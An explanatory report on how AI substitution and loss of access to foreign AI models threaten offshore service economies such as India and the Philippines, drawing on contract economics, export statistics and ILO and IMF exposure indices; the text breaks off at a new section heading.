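# Offshore service economies and foreign AI models: the risk of replacement and the risk of losing access

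## What are offshore service economies, and how much do they depend on exported services?

An offshore service economy is a country that earns a large share of its export income from office, support or software work done for clients abroad. India is by far the largest. The Philippines specialises in telephone support, and Uruguay, Poland, Romania and Ukraine export the work of programmers, accountants and help-desk staff. A bank in Ohio can send its customers' calls to Cebu or its invoices to Pune over an ordinary data connection, so very few of the workers travel. In the year to March 2026, Indian staff did 91.7 per cent of the country's exported software services away from the client's premises, according to central bank data in Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026).

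Clients may use artificial intelligence in place of offshore staff, and a foreign company or government can cut off the AI systems that staff now depend on. Both risks are easier to understand once it is clear how offshore services make money.

### How providers sell offshore work

The buyer is usually a company in a richer country. The seller is an offshore provider, meaning a locally or foreign-owned firm or in-house centre that does the work. Business process outsourcing (BPO) means hiring an outside firm to run a routine function such as a call centre, payroll or claims handling.

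The client mainly wants a lower wage bill, but it does not save the whole difference in wages. The provider has to rent offices, buy software, pay supervisors and make a profit, and the client needs some of its own staff to oversee the contract. The amounts below are invented and cover one customer-support agent for one month.

| Cost per agent, per month | At home | Offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $2,600 | $700 |
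| Payroll charges, desk, software, supervision | $900 | $1,000 |
| Provider's profit | none | $400 |
| Client's cost of managing the contract | none | $300 |
| **Total cost to the client** | **$3,500** | **$2,400** |

The offshore wage is 73 per cent lower, but the client saves only $1,100, or 31 per cent. That saving is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), cites an estimate by Marasigan that offshoring cuts costs by 20 to 40 per cent, even after the expense of setting up a business and getting access to infrastructure. An AI system therefore competes with the $2,400 the client pays rather than the $700 wage, so it can cost considerably more than a Filipino agent's pay and still win the contract.

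Providers often bill software projects by the hour. Call centres tend to charge by the seat, a fixed monthly fee for each trained agent at a desk. Newer outcome contracts base the bill on results, such as resolved calls or processed claims.

The choice of contract decides who gains when the work speeds up. Suppose the provider in the example has 100 agents who together handle 100,000 calls a month. It charges $2,100 a seat, so its revenue is $210,000, and after spending $170,000 it makes a profit of $40,000. If an AI assistant then shortens each call by a fifth, 80 agents can do the job. On a seat contract, the client pays for 80 seats, so revenue drops to $168,000 and profit to $32,000. If the client instead pays $2.10 for each call, revenue stays at $210,000 and profit rises to $74,000, less whatever the assistant costs. The client will probably ask for a lower price at the next renewal.

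Industry leaders in both of the big exporting countries say clients are moving towards paying for results. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, lists the shift from billable hours to result-driven work first among the industry's transitions in a foreword to its *India's Technology Services* (2026). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that clients of the Philippine industry increasingly pay for business outcomes instead of labour hours. These accounts describe a trend but do not count contracts, and much of the work is surely still billed by the hour or the seat.

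However the work is billed, the contract also sets measurable targets called service levels. A common target in call centres is to answer 80 per cent of calls within 20 seconds. A provider that misses its targets typically owes the client a discount, and repeated misses can give the client the right to end the contract.

Clients can leave for other reasons too, and the staff then bear much of the loss. Ammachchi describes a complaint to the Philippine labour department by former employees of TTEC, a Texas call-centre company, who said they lost their jobs because Verizon, the American telecoms company, had ended its contract. TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 agents on "floating status", which lets a Philippine employer suspend people for up to six months without dismissing them. Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, so a cancelled contract may barely show in public figures for some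 time.

### Call centres, IT services and global capability centres

Contact centres make and take calls for sales, customer service and technical support. Back offices do paperwork for businesses, chiefly in finance, accounting and personnel administration. Cucio and Hennig find that these two services bring in most of the Philippine industry's revenue. Contact centres employ most of its workers. The Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines counts 1.68 million people working in them, according to *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). That would be nearly nine in ten of the industry's jobs. The count may well include back-office staff employed by contact-centre companies, in which case the share of workers who handle calls is lower.

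India also has a large BPO business, but the country's main offshore business is IT services, which means writing, testing, connecting and maintaining software for other companies and running their computer systems. IT services brought in $147 billion in the year to March 2026, compared with $56 billion for BPO and $12 billion for engineering. Software products that Indian companies develop and sell abroad earned only $6.4 billion. So India mostly exports labour on other companies' software, which puts its programmers in much the same commercial position as the call-centre agent in the example.

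The Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025) puts about three quarters of India's BPO exports, $42.3 billion in the year to March 2025, in a residual category called "other BPO services". Finance, accounting and tax work came to $8.2 billion and business consulting to $3.8 billion. Exports of medical transcription and document management fell from $0.8 billion to $0.1 billion in a single year. Speech-recognition software can do transcription and could have caused this drop, but so could a change in which companies answered the survey or how they classified themselves.

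A global capability centre is an offshore office that a multinational owns and runs for its own use, employing the staff directly instead of paying an outside provider. India had 2,117 of these centres in the year to March 2026, with more than 2.36 million staff and an estimated revenue of $98.4 billion, according to a report by the consultancy Zinnov and the office-space company Awfis, covered in IANS's *India's GCC industry recorded revenue of $98.4 billion in FY26* (2026). A centre's only customer is usually its parent, which reimburses its costs and adds a margin, so the revenue figure reflects what parent companies spend rather than prices set by a market.

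These centres have changed who earns India's export income. In the year to March 2018, the ten largest listed IT companies, among them Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, had sales equal to 71.9 per cent of India's software services exports. By the year to March 2026 the ratio had fallen to 45.8 per cent, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The companies' sales grew 3.6 per cent in that last year, while the country's software services exports grew 12.8 per cent. The ratio overstates the companies' share of exports, because their consolidated sales include some business that isn't exported from India. The ten parent companies alone earned $67.3 billion in foreign currency, equal to 33 per cent of India's software services exports.

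Business Standard suggests that the growth of capability centres may explain this, and G Chokkalingam, who runs an Indian equity research firm, told the paper that the centres had taken market share from the listed outsourcing companies. If so, Indian exports can grow even in a year when those companies do badly, and their results are a poor gauge of how AI is affecting the country. The Philippines has far fewer capability centres. Manila Bulletin (2026) puts the number at around 160, and Ammachchi reports that they have created a little over 20,000 jobs so far.

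### How a provider uses a model it does not own

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a company has adjusted by training on vast amounts of text, computer code and other material until the program that uses them gives useful answers. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the model returns text, code or, increasingly, a decision about the next step in a longer task. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, need expensive specialised computers, and their makers mostly keep the parameters to themselves. Customers therefore use them remotely. A model provider, the company that trains a model and sells access to it, runs the model in its data centres, and customers' software sends requests to it through an interface called an API.

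A support agent in Manila may use software that suggests replies during a call. The software turns the caller's words into text, adds the relevant page of the client's rules and sends both over the internet to the model provider, along with a secret key that identifies the paying account. The provider's computers check the key, run the model and send back a draft, usually within seconds. The agent reads the draft and answers the caller. The provider charges by the amount of text the model receives and produces.

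The model runs entirely outside Manila. If the provider closes the account, withdraws the model or has to stop serving a country, the suggestions disappear from the agent's screen, even though the agent, the office and the contract are all still in place. A company can avoid this particular problem by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it can download and run itself, but it then has to own or rent the computers.

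### Losing the client and losing the tool

Substitution is a client's replacement of offshore labour with AI. An access cutoff is a firm's sudden loss of a model or software service it uses, whatever the cause. Both reduce a provider's income, substitution by lowering demand for its services and a cutoff by impairing its ability to deliver them.

Substitution lowers demand for the agents' work without affecting their ability to do it. In the worked example, a client that buys an automated call system no longer needs the 100 seats, or needs only 30 of them for the difficult calls. Clients tend to make this decision when a contract comes up for renewal or a pilot project ends, so the loss usually spreads over months or years and the provider has some time to look for other customers.

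A cutoff damages production instead. Economists would call it a supply shock, a sudden fall in the availability of something that production needs. Suppose the offshore provider has cut its staff to 80 because of the AI assistant, and the assistant suddenly stops working. The client still wants 100,000 calls answered a month, but 80 agents working at the old speed can answer only 80,000. At $2.10 a call, the provider loses $42,000 of billing a month, more than it earned in profit before it had the assistant, and missing its service levels costs extra. Hiring and training another 20 agents takes weeks. The decision to cut off access lies with a model provider or a government, and may result from a dispute that doesn't involve the offshore provider.

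Protecting against one risk also increases a provider's exposure to the other. The usual defence against replacement is to adopt AI early, so that the provider's price falls before the client looks elsewhere. Each step makes the provider more dependent on the model, and if it lays off the people who could do the work without AI, it loses its simplest backup. A provider that keeps AI out of its operations is safe from a cutoff but will probably lose business to competitors that use it.

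NITI Aayog lists both pressures under separate headings in its account of the industry's situation. One is automation that shrinks the traditional market for services. The other is the use of export controls as a bargaining tool in trade. Export controls are laws that require a government licence to supply goods, software or technology to foreigners.

The risk of replacement and the risk of losing access need separate evidence. Exposure is the degree to which AI could technically do or assist an occupation's tasks, and it does not forecast job losses. The harm from losing access depends on how much firms rely on one particular model.

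### How large the sectors are

India has more than one official figure for its software exports. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, surveys software exporters every year. In the latest round it contacted 7,569 companies, and the 2,363 that replied accounted for about 89 per cent of estimated exports. The survey estimate for the year to March 2026 was $221.4 billion, up 8.2 per cent. The figure in the RBI's balance of payments, the national record of transactions with foreigners, was $203.7 billion for the same year, up 12.8 per cent.

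Work at the client's premises seems to account for most of the gap between the survey and the balance of payments. The survey total includes $18.4 billion that Indian staff earned on site abroad, and without it the total is $203.0 billion. The resulting match with the balance of payments may be partly luck, since the same subtraction a year earlier leaves $185.7 billion, against $180.6 billion in the balance of payments. The two series differ more on growth than on size, so whether Indian exports appear to be speeding up depends on the series used. The RBI also publishes a wider total of $239.3 billion, which adds the local sales of Indian companies' foreign affiliates. Those sales are income for Indian firms, but people outside India do much of the work.

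Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, uses a broader measure. Its *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates industry revenue of $315 billion for the year to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports. The revenue figure also includes sales to domestic customers and $21 billion of hardware. Nasscom released the estimate in February, before the year had ended. In November Business Standard attributed an export figure of $264.4 billion to the association, and a later revision or a broader definition might explain the difference.

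The usual estimate of the sector's share of GDP is NITI Aayog's "nearly 7 per cent", on annual revenue of about $265 billion, which again includes domestic sales. These figures imply a GDP of a little over $3.8 trillion, so exports of $204 billion to $221 billion were between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP. The whole industry, including domestic work, employed 5.95 million people, up from 5.82 million a year before, according to Nasscom figures in the Indian business publication The Core. That is about one in a hundred workers in a labour force of around 600 million.

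Philippine figures come mainly from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), which uses calendar years and calls the industry IT-BPM, for information technology and business process management. The label covers animation, software development and engineering design as well as call centres and back offices, so "BPO" in a Philippine report can include programming that Indian statisticians would list under IT services. The trade publication Outsource Accelerator reports revenue of $40 billion and 1.9 million workers for 2025, and the industry expects $42 billion and 1.97 million workers in 2026. For 2028, IBPAP (2026) projects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion and a workforce of 1.85 million to 2.14 million, the low end of which is below the 2025 headcount.

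A fair estimate of the IT-BPM industry's share of Philippine GDP in 2025 is 8 to 8.5 per cent. Cucio and Hennig give two figures for 2023, 7.4 per cent in their summary and 8.1 per cent in the body of the paper. Only the second fits their revenue figure of $35.5 billion, because Philippine GDP was about $437 billion that year. Daily Tribune's *IBPAP to tweak IT-BPM's growth forecast* (2026) gives a more recent share of more than 8.5 per cent. Revenue of $40 billion would be 8.5 per cent of a $470 billion economy.

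The industry's share of the labour force has also risen slightly. It employed 1.7 million people in 2023, or 3.4 per cent of the total. If the labour force has stayed the same size, 1.9 million workers would be 3.8 per cent.

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to March 2026 | 2025, unless another year appears |
| Exports | $221.4bn in the RBI survey and $203.7bn in the balance of payments (Business Standard; Business Standard); $246bn estimated by Nasscom | $40bn of industry revenue (Outsource Accelerator) |
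| Share of GDP | Nearly 7% with domestic sales (NITI Aayog); 5–6% for exports alone, by calculation | Over 8.5% (Daily Tribune); 8.1% in 2023 (Cucio and Hennig) |
| Jobs | 5.95m, domestic work included (The Core) | 1.9m (Manila Bulletin) |
| Main clients | US 54.1%, UK 15.4%, rest of Europe 16.4% (Business Standard) | North America 70%, Europe 15%, Asia-Pacific 15% (Cucio and Hennig) |
| Kind of work | IT services 66%, BPO 25%, engineering 5%, software products 3% | Mostly contact centres, then back offices |
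| Global capability centres | 2,117, with 2.36m staff (IANS) | About 160 (Manila Bulletin) |

India and the Philippines both sell mainly to the United States, and India's dependence has grown slightly since a year earlier, when the American share of its exports was 52.9 per cent. NITI Aayog, which uses its own definition of the sector, puts India's American share at almost 60 per cent. This concentration matters for both risks. American companies' decisions about automation affect the two countries most, and several leading model providers are also American, so one government has power over both the customers and the tools.

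The Philippine client base is spread across industries. Banks, insurers and other financial companies provide 25 per cent of the business. Technology, media and telecoms companies provide 14 to 18 per cent, retailers another 14 to 18 per cent, and healthcare 11 to 15 per cent.

Uruguay, Poland, Romania and Ukraine sell the same kinds of service, but their industry bodies and central banks count different things. The figures that follow are also older and rougher than those in the table. The National Bank of Ukraine recorded roughly $6.5 billion of computer services exports in the balance of payments for 2024, a little over 3 per cent of GDP. These exports are overwhelmingly software development, and the United States is the largest buyer. Many Ukrainian programmers register as self-employed contractors, so company payrolls understate the workforce.

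ABSL, the association of business service companies and the main source of data on Poland's industry, counted more than 450,000 people working in service centres of all kinds in 2024. Most of these centres belong to foreign companies and handle finance, IT and customer support for Western European and North American parents, so Poland's industry resembles India's capability centres more than it does the Philippine call-centre trade.

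Romania's software employers' association, ANIS, covers software and IT companies but leaves out many of the shared service offices that would be counted in Poland. Its members sell mostly to Western Europe and the United States. Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, has a software industry that sells mostly to American clients. Its technology chamber, CUTI, reports on that industry, while the export agency Uruguay XXI publishes totals for "global services", a wider category that includes trading and financial operations run from the country's free zones. Comparing Uruguay's global-services total with Ukraine's computer-services total would make Uruguay look more dependent on software than it is.

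### Why so few workers weigh so much

The industry employs under 4 per cent of Philippine workers but takes in revenue worth over 8 per cent of GDP. The simplest explanation is that it earns more per worker. In 2023 its revenue was about $20,900 per worker, while the whole economy produced about $8,700 per member of the labour force.

Comparing the industry's sales with GDP somewhat overstates its share of the economy, because GDP measures value added, which is sales minus the goods and services a business buys in, such as rent, electricity and software licences. The overstatement is probably modest, since call centres spend most of their money on wages, which count as value added.

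Service exports affect the most people through foreign exchange. A client in the United States pays a Philippine provider in dollars. The provider needs pesos for wages, so it sells the dollars to its bank, which sells them to companies that import fuel, machinery or rice. Cucio and Hennig call changes in the Philippine BPO sector "macro-critical" because its revenue is nearly as large as the money that Filipinos working abroad send home. If fewer dollars came in, the peso would tend to weaken, and imports would cost more even for people who have never worked in a call centre. India also needs the foreign exchange, because it imports far more goods than it exports and service exports cover a large part of the difference. Clients pay for 72.6 per cent of India's software exports in dollars.

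A weaker currency partly offsets the harm to providers themselves, because they earn dollars and pay wages in pesos or rupees. It widens their margins and lets them cut prices, which helps them against competitors in other countries. It helps much less against software that costs a small fraction of the offshore price, and hardly at all when a provider has lost a tool it needs to deliver the work.

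Offshore service workers are formal employees whose employers withhold income tax and pay social contributions. In the Philippines, the next most common forms of work after a salaried job are self-employment and unpaid family work, which are much harder to tax. Workers in the sector also earn more than most, and the government taxes their spending as well. Losing a call-centre job therefore tends to cost the treasury more than losing an average job.

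The effects are easiest to see in city property. Providers lease whole floors or buildings, and their staff, many of whom work at night to match American office hours, rent rooms nearby and keep the food stalls and minibuses busy. Cucio and Hennig note spillovers to property and services in cities across the Philippines. Ammachchi lists recent openings in several parts of the country: a Concentrix site in Quezon City that should employ 4,000 people, a joint centre with 400 jobs in the Clark free port, and a Genpact office in Bohol, some 630 kilometres from Manila. A few hundred such salaries can sustain the rental market in a provincial town, and a single American client may be paying for most of them.

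Some of the income from exported services leaves the country again. Foreign-owned providers send profits to their parent companies, and software licences and AI model subscriptions are largely imports. When a Manila provider replaces 20 agents with an AI assistant that runs in an American data centre, the client's payment may stay the same, but part of the money that went to wages in Manila now goes to a model provider abroad. Export revenue would not reflect this change because it measures only what the client pays.

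## How much of this work could AI do?

Offshore staff spend their shifts reading, writing, talking and coding, so current AI can do at least part of almost every job in the industry. The size of that part is harder to establish, as is whether the client would still want a person for the rest. Researchers usually split each occupation into tasks, score how well AI could do each one, and count the people in high-scoring occupations. Most of the country figures below come from an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for employment.

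### How the ILO scores an occupation

*Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents the current index, which was built at the ILO and NASK, a Polish state research institute. The index covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) but not robots.

The index starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations, which is unusually detailed. Each entry maps to one of the 436 occupations in ISCO-08, the international classification. Most other indices start from O*NET, a US government database, and so describe how Americans work.

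In a survey, 1,640 workers from every major occupational group then rated how far AI could automate the tasks. Workers know their own jobs, but according to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a comparison of exposure indices, they often misjudge what technology can do because they fear it or don't know it well. The researchers therefore compared the workers' ratings with those of a small group of international experts, who discussed them in several Delphi-style rounds, according to a summary by Aix-Marseille University. In a Delphi exercise, experts typically give separate estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and revise their own.

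The researchers used the agreed ratings to build an AI assistant that predicted a score for each task in the ISCO documentation. According to an ILO explainer on eTrade for all, a United Nations trade platform, scores range from 0, meaning generative AI cannot do the task, to 1, meaning it could do all of it.

The ILO's earlier index, from 2023, relied mainly on the language model GPT-4 to score tasks, with little human input. The People Space's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* reports that many task scores fell after the ILO asked workers, because users found that a person still had to check work such as scheduling meetings or drafting emails. Scores for software professionals, database administrators and financial analysts rose as the models gained abilities.

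The last step classifies each occupation by the average of its task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the average. Occupations with low scores throughout count as not exposed, or as minimally exposed if a few of their tasks score moderately. The rest fall into four gradients. Gradient 1 has a low average and a wide spread, as in a job where AI could do some tasks but very little of others. The averages rise through gradients 2 and 3, and gradient 4 has the highest averages and little spread. The ILO expects AI mostly to assist people in gradients 1 and 2, and sees a growing risk of automation in gradients 3 and 4.

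### A support agent and a programmer

The scores in this example are invented, but the tasks resemble those that ISCO lists for a contact-centre clerk and a software developer.

| Contact-centre clerk | Score | Software developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the caller's details | 0.70 | Work out what the software must do | 0.45 |
| Answer routine questions | 0.65 | Design and write code | 0.70 |
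| Pass difficult cases to a supervisor | 0.40 | Agree with engineers how systems will connect | 0.25 |
| Handle invoices and payments | 0.55 | Test the software | 0.65 |
| Send out letters and forms | 0.75 | Correct errors in existing code | 0.65 |
| Suggest other products | 0.55 | Write documentation | 0.60 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **Average** | **0.55** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.12** | **Standard deviation** | **0.16** |

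A data-entry clerk whose four tasks score 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75 has an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of only 0.04, which leaves the clerk hardly any part of the job to fall back on. The developer's average is only slightly lower, but the scores vary more. The developer still has to find out what the client wants and agree with other teams on how the systems will fit together, and a tool that speeds up the coding leaves more time for this.

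The ILO's July 2026 brief on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN*, puts data-entry clerks in gradient 4 of the index and software developers in gradient 3. An ILO press release on eTrade for all suggests that developers, who are used to rapid technical change, may fare differently from workers with few digital skills.

Contact-centre clerks seem most likely to belong in gradient 3, since nearly all of their work is talking and typing. The ASEAN brief lists eight clerical occupations in gradient 4, including payroll, bookkeeping and general office clerks, but not contact-centre clerks. They must still be in gradients 1 to 3, because Huynh and Weidenkaff, in *Navigating Generative AI’s transformations in ASEAN labour markets*, find that 93.7 per cent of clerical jobs in the Philippines are in one of the four gradients. Contact-centre clerks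 make up roughly 2 per cent of all Filipino workers, on Cucio and Hennig's figures, so they could fit into the remaining 6.3 per cent of clerical jobs only if about a third of Filipino workers were clerks.

Only 37.8 per cent of Philippine clerical jobs are in gradient 4, the top gradient, compared with 67.5 per cent in Indonesia and 64.9 per cent in Viet Nam. The Philippine share is probably lower because the country's many call-centre staff count as clerical workers but are not in gradient 4. Measuring the risk by gradient 4 alone therefore misses the main offshore occupation in the Philippines.

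The index also describes a list of tasks, not how workers divide their time among them. If every task counts equally, answering routine questions is a sixth of the hypothetical clerk's job, but a real agent may spend most of a shift on it. A system that did that one task well could remove most of the agent's hours even if the occupation's score was moderate.

### One job in four

The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports in *Generative AI and Jobs* that about a quarter of workers worldwide are in one of the four gradients and 3.3 per cent are in gradient 4. The share of jobs exposed rises with national income because richer countries have more office workers. In the 2025 index, it is 11 per cent in low-income countries, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income and 34 per cent in high-income countries.

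The ASEAN average is 22.9 per cent, or nearly 80 million workers, with 3.3 per cent in gradient 4. The Philippines is at 28.1 per cent, second to Singapore's 42.2 per cent and well above Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand, which are all between 20 and 22 per cent. The ILO attributes the Philippine figure partly to the country's service-oriented economy and outsourcing industry.

The outsourcing industry employs under 4 per cent of Filipino workers, so even if all of them were in exposed occupations, they would directly account for less than four of the 28 percentage points. Shop assistants, office staff and bank employees in the domestic economy make up much of the rest. Huynh and Weidenkaff report that nearly nine in ten Philippine finance and insurance jobs are exposed. The regional pattern does follow the outsourcing industry, with about two in five jobs exposed in metropolitan Manila and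 more than 30 per cent in neighbouring Central Luzon and Calabarzon.

Newspapers reported slightly different ILO figures for the Philippines earlier in 2026. In February, BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) gave 27.2 per cent, or 12.7 million workers, with 3.6 per cent in the top category. In April, Sinaking's *PHL jobs vulnerable to GenAI estimated at 28%* (2026) reported "nearly 28%", probably the upper end of the rounded 21 to 28 per cent range that Huynh and Weidenkaff give for the region.

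The February and July estimates most likely differ because they use labour force surveys from different years. The July brief uses Philippine data for 2023. The February figures imply total employment of about 46.7 million, which is closer to the 2022 level of about 47 million than to the 2023 level of about 48 million. If the surveys do differ, the increase of 0.9 percentage points reflects a change in the jobs people held rather than more capable AI, since the task scores had not changed.

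Women's jobs are much more exposed to AI than men's. BusinessWorld reports that 40.3 per cent of Filipino women's jobs are exposed, double the rate for men. Women in the Philippines and Thailand are three to four times as likely as men to hold a gradient 4 job. An ILO study covered in Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026) found women more exposed than men in 88 per cent of the countries it analysed. In high-income countries, 9.6 per cent of women's jobs are in the top category, nearly three times the share for men, according to UN News (2025). This is because women hold many more of the clerical and administrative jobs, while men are more likely to drive, build or operate machines.

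### Will AI assist the worker or replace them?

The IMF working paper on the Philippines by Cucio and Hennig addresses this question more directly by adding a second score. Its exposure score comes from an index by Felten and colleagues (2021), which links ten uses of AI, such as translation, speech recognition and reading comprehension, to the abilities that each of 774 American occupations requires. The second score, by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), measures complementarity, the likelihood that AI will assist a worker rather than take over the work. It combines six features of an occupation: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, how critical the decisions are, how routine the work is, and the skill it needs. A lawyer scores high on both measures, because software can draft a contract but clients and courts still want a person to be responsible for it.

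An occupation counts as highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, and the same rule applies to complementarity. Cucio and Hennig matched the scores to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022, which covers about 80,000 employed people.

The IMF study found that 36 per cent of workers are highly exposed to AI, and that 61 per cent of those are also highly complementary. That group is 22 per cent of the workforce and includes managers, teachers and engineers. The other highly exposed workers, 14 per cent of the workforce, have low complementarity, and the study considers them at risk of replacement. Business process outsourcing has a larger proportion of these workers than any other part of the service sector, because contact-centre clerks make up 73 per cent of its workers. Accountants, auditors and administrative clerks are in the same group, so much back-office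 work is also at risk.

The IMF's 36 per cent and the ILO's 28.1 per cent measure different things. The IMF sets its cutoff for high exposure at the median, so its figure is the share of Filipino workers in the more exposed half of occupations. That figure would still be 36 per cent if every task became twice as easy to automate. The ILO instead compares each job with a fixed scale.

The estimated split between workers AI would assist and those it could replace also depends on how detailed the data are. Cucio and Hennig repeated their analysis with coarser ILO statistics, which distinguish 43 occupations instead of 436. The total share of highly exposed workers barely changed, at 37 per cent, but the share at risk of replacement almost doubled, from 14 to 27 per cent. Broad categories group very different jobs together, so estimates of this split for countries without detailed surveys should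 be treated with caution.

For call centres, the IMF approach is probably more informative. Someone who rings to ask about a bill rarely cares who answers, provided the answer is right, and complementarity captures this better than the spread of task scores does. The result is still not a forecast. Cucio and Hennig cite a 2017 ILO study that rated 89 per cent of Philippine outsourcing workers as being at high risk of automation because of cloud computing and software that repeats routine office steps, but the industry has grown since then.

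### Internet access and what people do at work

Both methods assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), by ILO and World Bank researchers, tests that assumption and the assumption that every exposed worker can use AI. It applies the 2025 index to 135 countries with 67 per cent of the world's employment. About 17 per cent of jobs are in gradients 1 and 2, where AI would mostly assist, and 8 per cent are in gradients 3 and 4.

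Some workers whom AI could help cannot use an online assistant because they have no internet connection. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them are online. Across the countries with suitable data, 441.8 million jobs are in the two assistance gradients, and 66.9 million of those workers have no internet access. The workers whom AI might replace are much better connected. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 per cent are in gradients 3 and 4, and 72 per cent of those are online. Poor infrastructure therefore delays the gains from AI but offers little protection against the losses. Adjusting for internet access makes no difference for offshore staff, because anyone who serves American customers from Cebu already has a good connection.

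The second correction accounts for differences in what people with the same job title do. A bookkeeper in a poor country, for example, may spend much of the week handling paper. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used surveys from 46 countries that asked workers how often they read documents, solve problems, use a computer or do physical work. In highly exposed occupations, workers in developing countries did fewer analytical tasks and more manual tasks than those in rich countries. Adjusting for this moved countries such as Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka down the exposure ranking and moved Japan and Singapore up. The researchers conclude that ordinary indices overstate exposure in poorer countries.

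Cucio and Hennig draw the opposite conclusion from the same research, by Caunedo and colleagues (2023). They argue that if jobs in developing countries are more routine, they are easier to automate, so the Philippine estimates are conservative. Whether routine work raises or lowers exposure depends on the tasks involved. Generative AI cannot file paper or carry parcels, but it handles repetitive reading and typing well.

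Neither adjustment fits offshore work closely, because both describe a national average. An agent in Cebu follows the client's script on the client's screens, much as an agent in Ohio would, so the reduction that makes sense for a Ghanaian office clerk probably should not apply. Clients also tend to keep complicated cases at home and send repeatable ones abroad, which raises the exposure of offshore jobs, as Cucio and Hennig suspect. The World Bank's surveys of developing countries are also old, dating from 2012 to 2016, and cover only cities.

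### India, Uruguay, Poland, Romania and Ukraine

Far fewer national figures are available for the other offshore economies. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler plot four of the five on charts without printing their percentages, and leave out Ukraine. The 2025 index's averages for each income group give a rough idea of the missing percentages.

| Country | Data in the 135-country paper | Average exposure in its income group |
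|---|---|---|
| India | 2022 survey of 163,575 people, with fairly detailed occupations | 20% (lower-middle income) |
| Uruguay | 2023 survey of 45,502 people, with fully detailed occupations | 34% (high income) |
| Poland | 2023 survey of 3,187 people, with fully detailed occupations | 34% (high income) |
| Romania | Employment totals, with scores borrowed from a similar country | 34% (high income) |
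| Ukraine | Not covered | Not covered |

The average exposure for an income group can differ widely from a single country's exposure. The Philippines is a lower-middle-income country, and its exposure is eight points above the average for that group. The Polish estimate should fit local conditions better than most, because the index began with Polish tasks.

Even an exact national exposure rate would be a poor guide to the industry, because India's technology services employ only about one worker in a hundred. If AI became able to do every task in the sector, India's exposure rate would rise by at most about one percentage point, even though the country's largest source of service exports would be in serious trouble. The exposure gradients of the occupations that providers employ are a better guide.

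| Offshore work | ILO gradient | Cucio and Hennig's rating | Countries where it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and office clerical work | 4 | High exposure, low complementarity | Philippines, India, Poland |
| Accounting | 3 | High exposure, low complementarity | India, Poland |
| Software development | 3 | Not among their examples | India, Ukraine, Romania, Uruguay |
| Telephone and chat support | Below 4, probably 3 | High exposure, low complementarity | Philippines |

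By this measure, the software exporters are highly exposed across nearly their whole industry, even though few of their workers are in the top gradient. Their exposed jobs are also well paid. In the Philippines, Indonesia, Cambodia and Viet Nam, employees in gradient 3 earn more per hour than those in any other category, including gradient 4, according to the ILO's ASEAN brief.

### In which direction the measures err

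Exposure scores reflect what AI could do when the scores were set. The ILO published its current scores in May 2025, and its ASEAN brief of July 2026 still uses them. Models have improved a great deal since then, particularly at writing and repairing software, so the scores are probably too low today, and those for programmers are likely to be furthest behind. The ILO recorded a rise in software scores between 2023 and 2025, and an index based on 2026 models would presumably show a further rise.

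The scores tend to overstate job losses. A company has to buy the AI system, connect it to its records, satisfy regulators and put up with the system's mistakes, so it will automate only if the savings are large enough. The ILO cites research by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) suggesting that cost will strongly influence how far the technology spreads. Low wages strongly discourage automating a poor country's domestic jobs, but they matter less for offshore work, where the client compares the cost of AI with the full cost of the service, not just the agent's wage.

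The indices also count a job in the country where the worker lives, but the client's head office abroad may decide whether to automate it. An American bank can switch its calls to an AI system in Ohio without fast internet in Cebu or a Philippine manager who understands the technology. The Philippines ranks second in ASEAN on exposure to AI and fourth on preparedness. Better preparation would help local firms use AI themselves, but foreign clients could replace Filipino staff either way. The usual assurance that developing countries will adopt AI slowly therefore only partly applies to offshore jobs, and measures of risk that rely on it are too low.

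Work can also disappear without a machine taking it over. The ILO's comparison of indices gives the example of typewriter mechanics, whose repairs became unnecessary with the arrival of word processors. Support calls could disappear in the same way. If a customer asks a chatbot how to restart a router, or the router finds its own fault, the call never reaches Manila. The indices miss this loss because the agent's tasks have the same scores as before. They also miss gains, which may be large. When a service becomes cheaper, clients may buy more of it, and a firm that could afford only email support might add a telephone line.

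A shock to one occupation spreads to others. Accountants who lose their jobs look for work in auditing or compliance, and worsen the prospects of people whose tasks AI can barely do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025), whose review the ILO's comparison draws on, find that highly exposed American occupations share skills and career paths with many others, while manual and care jobs have few such links. In a city with several large providers, people leaving call centres and back offices would compete for the same few alternatives.

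Which jobs look exposed also depends on the index. Frey and Osborne (2017) asked machine-learning experts about automation before generative AI existed. Their scores fall as wages rise (a correlation of −0.56), while those of Felten and colleagues rise with wages (0.54). A government that relied on the older scores would have worried about its clerks and thought its better-paid professionals fairly safe.

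### What people already use AI for

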